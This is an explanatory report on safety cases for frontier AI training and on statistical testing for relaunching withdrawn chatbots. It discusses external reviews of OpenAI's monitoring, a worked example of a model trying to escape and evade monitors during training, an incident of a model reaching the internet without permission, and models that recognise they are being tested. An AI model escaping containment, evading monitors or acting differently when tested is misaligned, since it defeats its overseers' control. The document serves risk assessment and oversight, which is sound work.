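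OpenAI let outsiders examine some of its defences before the September pause. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that study AI safety, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times reported in October, in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, that they found several weaknesses in the company's internal system, including its monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

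The review ended almost six weeks before the start of the pause that OpenAI lifted on 1 October, so these were not the repairs the company made before resuming. The lack of verification still matters if OpenAI relied on the same monitoring system in October. An announced fix can leave much of a problem in place. In Reuters' second round of tests on Grok, two thirds of the prompts still worked.

The public can check even less than the reviewers could. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They expected future reviews to be more transparent. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier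 laboratories largely set their own rules for managing these risks, and had called for independent verification.

### How a safety case works

On the day OpenAI announced that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, it proposed a more formal way to decide whether training should continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

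A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that the method spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, firms had mostly shown that their products complied with design rules. This did not encourage them to look for dangers the rules left out. In a safety case, the developer starts by assuming the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. Someone else reviews the argument before the people in charge make a decision.

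Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The example in the table is imaginary.

| Part | What it contains | Example for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system and the conditions that the case covers | One model and one training run, without live internet access |
| Objective | What the developer has to show | A chance below 1% that the model enters an outside organisation's systems during the run |
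| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the objective is met | The model would have to try, get out and avoid being stopped in time |
| Evidence | Tests, records and expert reviews | Attempts to escape, trials of the monitors, checks on repairs |

The argument in this example has three steps because OpenAI's guidelines cover three kinds of protection. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these are training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. The probability of harm is then

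P(harm) = P(tries) × P(gets out, if it tries) × P(not stopped, if it gets out)

If the three probabilities are 10%, 5% and 20%, the result is 0.1%, comfortably below the objective of 1%.

The conditions in the formula matter because a developer might measure the second probability with a weak model that tries obvious routes, and the third with staged incidents that are easy to notice. A model that really tried to escape might be better at both escaping and hiding. If it escaped half the time and the monitors then failed to stop it 80% of the time, the probability of harm would be 4%, forty times the first estimate. If the same ability defeats several layers of protection, together they give much less safety than their separate failure rates suggest.

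OpenAI's guidelines include several checks on the people who write the case. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that a member of another team has to look for flaws in the argument, independently assess the risk, and write a dissenting report. The training team must respond to it. The chief scientist and the senior leaders responsible for research and safety then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check that the case is valid. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security weakness, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run immediately. Training also pauses automatically when staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time.

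The proposal covers reinforcement learning, not deployment, so it wouldn't govern the return of a product like Luda or Kumma. OpenAI was still introducing the measures internally when it published them. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each increase in AI capability brings unexpected behaviour. It also recommended thresholds that would block a run if a model too often recognised that it was being tested, but the press accounts give no values for these thresholds and mention no maximum probability of harm.

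*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate on safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". Buhl and colleagues note that even in older industries, few studies have measured whether safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics argue that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is very difficult to write and difficult to review.

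### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case can involve two probabilities. The first is the risk that the developer promises not to exceed. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a risk below one in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test could confirm such a figure directly, since by the rule of three it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer has to argue for it instead, and the argument may be wrong. The second probability is the developer's confidence in that argument. Buhl and colleagues want developers to explain how confident they are in each claim and in the conclusion.

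If c is the probability that the argument is sound, r is the risk if it is sound, and s is the risk if it is not, the overall risk is

c × r + (1 − c) × s

If r is one in 10 million, s is 1% and the developer is 99% confident in its argument, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, which is a thousand times r. Almost all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. The developer would have to reduce that chance to about one in 100,000 to bring the overall risk near one in 10 million.

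Confidence also falls as an argument gets longer, so a case can look convincing at every step and still be a poor basis for a decision. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only 77% sure that all five are true. If the claims are related, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

One objection is that these numbers would be only opinion. A tester can count how many replies in a million are harmful, but nobody can train the same new model a million times to count how often its safety case is wrong. The people who choose the number may also want the training to go ahead. Writing "99%" could make a guess look like a measurement and add to the false assurance that critics already fear.

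The number does begin as an opinion, as the objection says, but a reviewer forms that opinion whether or not they state a number. A reviewer who lets a run continue has judged the risk low enough, and without a number nobody else can see how low they thought it was. The expert testers who disliked the GPT-4o update also had an opinion, and it was more accurate than the measurements. If OpenAI had asked each of them to estimate the chance that the company would have to withdraw the update within a month, it could have weighed their estimates against the A/B test and used them later to decide whose judgement to trust.

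Reviewers can also score a stated probability against what happens. Most safety cases will contain claims that turn out true or false within weeks, for example that a new team won't find another way out in the next 30 days, or that the monitors will catch at least 95% of staged violations. OpenAI plans to pause runs when a problem invalidates a safety case, so it can also forecast whether that will happen. If a firm gives 95% confidence to each of 40 such claims, it should expect about 2 to fail. If 10 fail, reviewers will know to put less trust in the firm's next 95% estimate.

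If OpenAI had said on 18 August that there was a 2% chance of another model reaching the internet without permission within two months, the September incident would have given that forecast a Brier score of 0.96. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.49. One score proves little, but it would have started a forecasting record, which OpenAI does not yet have.

The dissenting report could include a second forecast. If the dissenter and the training team each write down a probability before discussing the case, the reviewers can see how far they disagree. Suppose the team puts the chance that its argument is wrong at 1% and the dissenter puts it at 20%. With the values used above, the dissenter's estimate makes the overall risk 20 times as high. The reviewers then know they have to settle that disagreement before anyone looks at more test results.

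This reply works better for moderate probabilities than for extreme ones. A few dozen resolved claims can show whether a firm is overconfident when it says 90%. But to show from its record alone that its arguments are wrong less than once in 100,000 times, a firm would need about 300,000 resolved claims as difficult as the one at issue, with no errors. OpenAI's forecasts from deployment simulation have the same limitation. The risk if the argument is wrong, s, is even harder to check, because the firm can learn it only from cases where its safety argument has already failed.

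## How much evidence a relaunch would need

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear reactors faced this problem decades before firms released chatbots built on large language models. Their regulators wanted failure rates too low for any practical test to confirm. The engineers' work shows which promises a firm could support before a relaunch and how to design tests for them.

### What testing could not show about aircraft software

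Safety-critical equipment on a civil airliner must cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why this requirement is reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take, using the same formula that gives a recurrence probability, with n as the number of inputs the software receives. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

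Repairing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. In an experiment whose data Butler and Finelli used, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. When they extended the trend, they found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required rate, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

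A repair can also add a fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can show that a repair hasn't done so. A good record on earlier projects is limited evidence. With a uniform prior, ten perfect relaunches in a row would give only a 92% probability that the eleventh would also be perfect.

Many firms put a separate filter behind a model. The two may fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. A firm therefore has to test the model and the filter as one product.

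The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on errors, because its drafters had no method they trusted to check one. It specifies good practice and documentation instead. FoloToy similarly described its safety work to parents without giving any results.

Chatbots are easier to test than flight controls in that a firm can run thousands of test conversations at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can confirm a very low failure rate if the system receives inputs slowly in use and the tests run fast. A system that handled one input a month, and that testers could check in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. A chatbot receives inputs far more often, but running conversations in parallel speeds up its tests too. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stress that they never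 set a fixed limit on what testing can show. They argue that as computing gets cheaper, doubts about the test equipment and about whatever judges the answers, which for a chatbot is the grader, become more important than the number of tests.

### Fifty-eight billion tests for a billion responses

Suppose a firm wants to promise a 95% chance that a failure will not return in the next billion responses. The failure rate p must satisfy (1 − p)^1,000,000,000 = 0.95, so

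p = −ln 0.95 / 1,000,000,000

which is about 5 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher takes 3/p independent tests without a failure, or about 58 billion.

| Claim | Failure rate required | Clean tests required | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of no failure in 1 billion responses | 5 in 100 billion | 58 billion | 22 months |
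| 95% chance of no failure in 1 million responses | 5 in 100 million | 58 million | 16 hours |
| No more than one failure per 100,000 responses | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 minutes |

In the first two rows, the number of tests is about 58 times the number of responses the promise covers, because 3 divided by −ln 0.95 is about 58. The ratio is the same whatever the size of the service. To cover one day of use, a firm would need as much computing for the test as it uses in 58 days of service, and covering a year would take 58 years' worth.

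The firm could collect the evidence required in the last row because it would be making a much weaker promise, that the failure will stay uncommon. At one failure per 100,000 responses, a billion responses would contain 10,000 failures, so the firm should admit that the failure will almost certainly return.

Starting from a uniform prior lowers the first figure, but reaching a 95% chance of a billion clean uses would still take 19 billion clean tests, which is impractical. This method needs fewer tests because it averages over all possible failure rates, rather than requiring 95% confidence that the rate is low enough.

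Strong prior evidence can further reduce the testing needed. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers a self-driving car whose makers are 90% sure that it causes no more than one fatal event per 10 billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, they need about 75 million miles without a fatal event, instead of 300 million. The same reasoning would cut 58 billion tests to about 15 billion. But the firm would need good reason to be 90% sure that a chatbot it had just withdrawn now fails less than once in about 2 trillion responses.

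### What the old version's record is worth

A relaunched product usually replaces one with a long record of use, and its engineers believe they have improved it. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much confidence in the new system these two facts justify. They model an assessor who believes, with probability 1 − α, that the old system's failure rate was no higher than A and, with probability c, that the new system's rate is no higher than the old one's.

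Many priors fit these beliefs. An assessor who picked a convenient one could bring in optimism that no evidence supports. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by considering every prior that fits and using the one that gives the worst result. Before any tests, and provided that c is larger than α, the highest expected failure rate for the new system is

1 − (c − α)(1 − A)

The probability that both beliefs are true is at least c − α. If both are true, the new rate is at most A. Otherwise, the new system could fail every time.

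Clean tests quickly make such extreme cases implausible. If w stands for c − α, the highest expected failure rate after n clean tests is the largest value, over all rates z between A and 1, of

[wA(1 − A)^n + (1 − w)z(1 − z)^n] / [w(1 − A)^n + (1 − w)(1 − z)^n]

Suppose a firm is 99% sure that its old chatbot failed on no more than one request in 1,000. The table shows the result if the firm is 90% sure that its patch made matters no worse, and if it is only 50% sure. The 90% case is one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples.

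| Clean tests | Highest expected failure rate, 90% sure | Highest expected failure rate, 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.129% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.103% |

After 1,000 tests, it hardly matters how much the firm trusted its patch. But neither column will ever fall below 0.1%, however many clean tests the firm adds, because the stated beliefs allow for a new chatbot that fails exactly once in 1,000 times and don't include a probability for any lower rate. A chatbot with that failure rate would pass 10,000 tests in a row only about once in 22,000 attempts, so the 0.1% floor is plainly too pessimistic after such a run. An assessor who ignored the old system and started from a uniform prior would expect a failure rate of about one in 10,000 after the same clean run.

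Littlewood and colleagues' remedy is to state the probability that the old system was much better than A, or even perfect. In their example, a 50% belief that it was perfect lowers the result after 10,000 clean tests to 3.7 in 100,000. A firm that withdrew its product can't use this remedy, because the old version is known to have failed. The firm can therefore use the old record to help rule out a disastrous patch, but not to show that the new failure rate is acceptable when the old one wasn't.

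Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's record as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old failure rate has an expected value of about one in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests, this prior gives an expected rate of 0.9 in 100,000 for the new system, while the conservative method gives 2.6 in 100,000. The prior leaves out the possibility that a patch turned a terrible system into a mediocre one, which can pass many more tests before it fails.

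### A relaunch test for an invented chatbot

Porter is a hypothetical chatbot that answered passengers' questions for a railway company. The company withdrew Porter after it mocked a passenger who had asked about wheelchair ramps. The company now wants to bring Porter back and expects it to send 2 million replies in the first ten weeks.

The company first defines the failure class in writing as any reply, on the website, the app or the phone line, that insults a passenger because of disability, race, religion, sex or sexuality. Because the definition is based on the kind of harm, an insult with a new cause still counts. The company then sets a limit of one such reply per 100,000. At that limit, it would expect 20 in ten weeks. It should publish that number before the relaunch, because passengers may think 20 is too many.

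A test of 300,000 replies with no failures would meet the limit. The company would do better to draw half the messages from ordinary traffic and half from messages close to the original failure, including rewordings. If it drew them all from ordinary traffic and only 1% of passengers mentioned disability or another protected subject, just 3,000 messages would resemble the one that went wrong. Salako and colleagues show that if a test includes more of the risky kinds of input than real use does, and the chance of failure for each kind stays the same, the failure rate in the test is at least as high as in real use. All 300,000 failure-free replies then count towards the limit.

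The shortcut depends on the company correctly guessing which messages are risky. If Porter now insults people who ask about refunds, the second half of the test would miss it, and the company would have to rely on the 150,000 ordinary messages, which support a limit of only one in 50,000. A wrong guess therefore weakens the claim by no more than a factor of two.

Rewordings of the same message may also not be independent tests. Suppose the second half consists of 1,500 messages, each in 100 versions, and Porter treats all the versions of a message alike. The company has then in effect run only 1,500 tests near the original failure, and can claim only that Porter fails on fewer than one in 500 such messages. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds that account for the assessor's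 doubts about independence. A simpler precaution is to use more messages and fewer versions of each.

A test that allows no failures can also reject a good product. If Porter's true failure rate were one in a million, a tenth of the limit, Porter would still fail such a test about a quarter of the time. The company can avoid this by testing more replies and allowing a few failures, as long as it sets both numbers in advance.

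| Failures allowed | Replies needed to show one in 100,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 97% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 99% |

An outside tester should draw the messages, keep them from Porter's engineers and count every attempt. A version whose rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the company submits 14 slightly different versions with that rate, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will pass by luck. After a failed attempt, the tester needs new messages, since engineers can easily fix the replies to the old ones.

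### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Nobody will read 300,000 replies, so a model has to grade them. If the grader flags a share r of all replies, catches a share s of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless replies, the true failure rate is

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. Suppose the grader flags 50 of the 300,000 replies and catches 95% of real failures. If it wrongly flags 10 in every 100,000 harmless replies, the corrected failure rate is 7.0 per 100,000. If it wrongly flags 15, the corrected rate is 1.8. The company would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely to tell these cases apart.

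People can much more easily read the 50 flagged replies and discard the false alarms. To estimate how many failures the grader missed, the outside tester can hide 500 replies that people have already judged abusive among the others. If the grader catches 475 of them, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least 93% of failures, provided that the hidden replies are as hard to spot as Porter's own. The company then needs 300,000/0.93 clean replies, or about 322,000. Because this result relies on two claims, each at 95% confidence, the company can strictly be only 90% sure that both are true. About 400,000 clean replies would restore 95% confidence overall.

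### Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

Even if Porter passes the test, passengers may use it in ways the test didn't include. Releasing it to a few passengers at first gives the company evidence from real use while a failure would affect few people. If the true rate with passengers were one insult per 1,000 replies, the first 10,000 replies would almost certainly reveal the problem, with about ten insults. A full release with no monitoring would produce about 2,000 insults.

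The table shows a possible plan. The third column gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate if Porter has not failed by the end of the stage, and the fourth gives the number of failures expected in the next stage at that rate.

| Stage | Total replies so far | Upper bound, per 100,000 | Failures in next stage at that bound | Pause if failures reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 10,000 replies | 10,000 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
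| 2: 90,000 replies | 100,000 | 3.0 | 9 | 5 |
| 3: 300,000 replies | 400,000 | 0.75 | 12 | 9 |
| 4: 1.6 million replies over eight weeks | 2 million | 0.15 | – | 7 in any week |

Each stage is larger than the last, but an undetected fault could harm roughly the same number of people in each. These bounds come from real traffic, so they don't depend on whether the test messages were realistic or whether Porter recognised the test, though they still depend on the grader.

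The pause numbers in the last column are fairly high because the company checks the count many times. In stage 4, Porter sends 200,000 replies a week, so it would produce two failures a week on average if it were exactly at the limit. Five or more would occur by chance in about 5% of weeks, so over eight weeks a pause number of five would give a 35% chance of pausing a product that met its limit. Raising the number to seven cuts this to less than 4%. Across all four stages, a product exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of an unnecessary pause. If the true rate were five times the limit, the company would have a 98% chance of pausing by the end of stage 3.

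Repeated checks can also give false reassurance. Suppose the company restarts the count after every failure and relaunches Porter as soon as it has 300,000 clean replies in a row. A chatbot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would achieve such a run after an average of 1.9 million replies, and a worse one would also achieve it eventually. The company has to decide beforehand how many replies it will test or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. It also has to publish the failures that came before the clean run.

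Before stage 1, the company also publishes a forecast, such as six abusive replies over the ten weeks, with a 95% chance of between 1 and 20. At that rate, the probability of at least one is 99.8%. Afterwards it publishes the count for each stage, the number of replies graded, the share of planted failures that the grader caught and any pauses. A count of 15 would fit the forecast, while a count of 60 would discredit it. If the company ends the release early, it has to scale the forecast to the number of replies Porter sent.

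### Whether severity and speed matter more

Some engineers would reject this approach. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe practitioners they respect who think that nobody can put a probability on design faults, and that demanding one wastes money and tempts firms to delude themselves. Someone who took this view of chatbots might tell the railway company to spend its money on making failures less harmful and stopping them sooner.

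A fast response matters when failures come in a burst. Suppose a faulty update makes Porter insult one passenger in 100. At 200,000 replies a week, that is about 12 insults an hour. If the company takes 16 hours to notice and reverse the update, as xAI did with Grok in July 2025, Porter will insult about 190 people, compared with six if the company takes half an hour. Tests before the relaunch couldn't have measured this risk, because the update didn't exist yet.

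A fast response helps much less with failures that are rare and scattered. If Porter insults 20 people over ten weeks, each on a different subject, there is no single fault to switch off. Even a fast response also comes too late for someone who has already followed a recipe for poison, or whose altered photograph has spread online.

A firm has to consider severity from the start because it determines the acceptable failure rate. An insult in one of every 100,000 replies may be tolerable, but a fatal instruction at that rate would not be. For the most severe failures, the acceptable rate may be so low that no test can confirm it, in which case the sceptics are right that a number from testing would mislead. The firm can still change the product so that its safety depends less on the model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers may never assume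 that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate systems have to provide the rest of the protection. Similarly, a cooking chatbot could refuse to answer any question about wild mushrooms and refer people to an expert.

Even if the company relies on severity and speed, it still needs probabilities, because it has to know how often failures are likely to occur before it can decide how many people should be on call. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar reply to the sceptics in their 2011 article. They point out that anyone who argues that one set of safety practices is better than another is claiming that it makes accidents less likely.

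### What the EU and China ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), asks developers of the most advanced models to set their own threshold for acceptable risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its chairs describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the chapter must define measurable levels of risk before deciding on a release, and should go ahead only if every systemic risk is acceptable. This prevents them from relaxing the standard at the last minute. But they decide for themselves what is acceptable, and they base the levels on what a model can do. A level such as "the model can guide a beginner through making a weapon" is measurable, but it doesn't include the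 probability that the model will do so for a given user.

Developers also have to send the EU's AI Office a report on these risks before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP, which lists staged access among the chapter's examples of safety measures. A railway company that only used someone else's model would normally fall outside these rules, and so would most of the failures that lead firms to withdraw chatbots.

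METR (2025) has published a template for the safety frameworks that developers write under the code, with a section headed "Similarly safe or safer models". To fill it in, a developer will probably have to compare a new model with an older one. Littlewood and colleagues' result is a reason for caution here, because showing that a new model is no worse than the last one supports a low failure rate only if the developer has good evidence that the last model's rate was low.

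China's approach is closer to a failure rate. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the basic safety of generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. A related Chinese technical document, available in English as ETO's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, defines a "sampling qualified rate" as the percentage of samples that contain none of 31 listed risks. Outsiders could check this percentage by drawing their own sample. But like Luda's 99% target, it combines many kinds of failure, so a service could score well while repeating the failure that caused its withdrawal. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, which introduces an English translation of the 2025 standard, also questions whether the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese firms compete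 and how quickly they replace their models.
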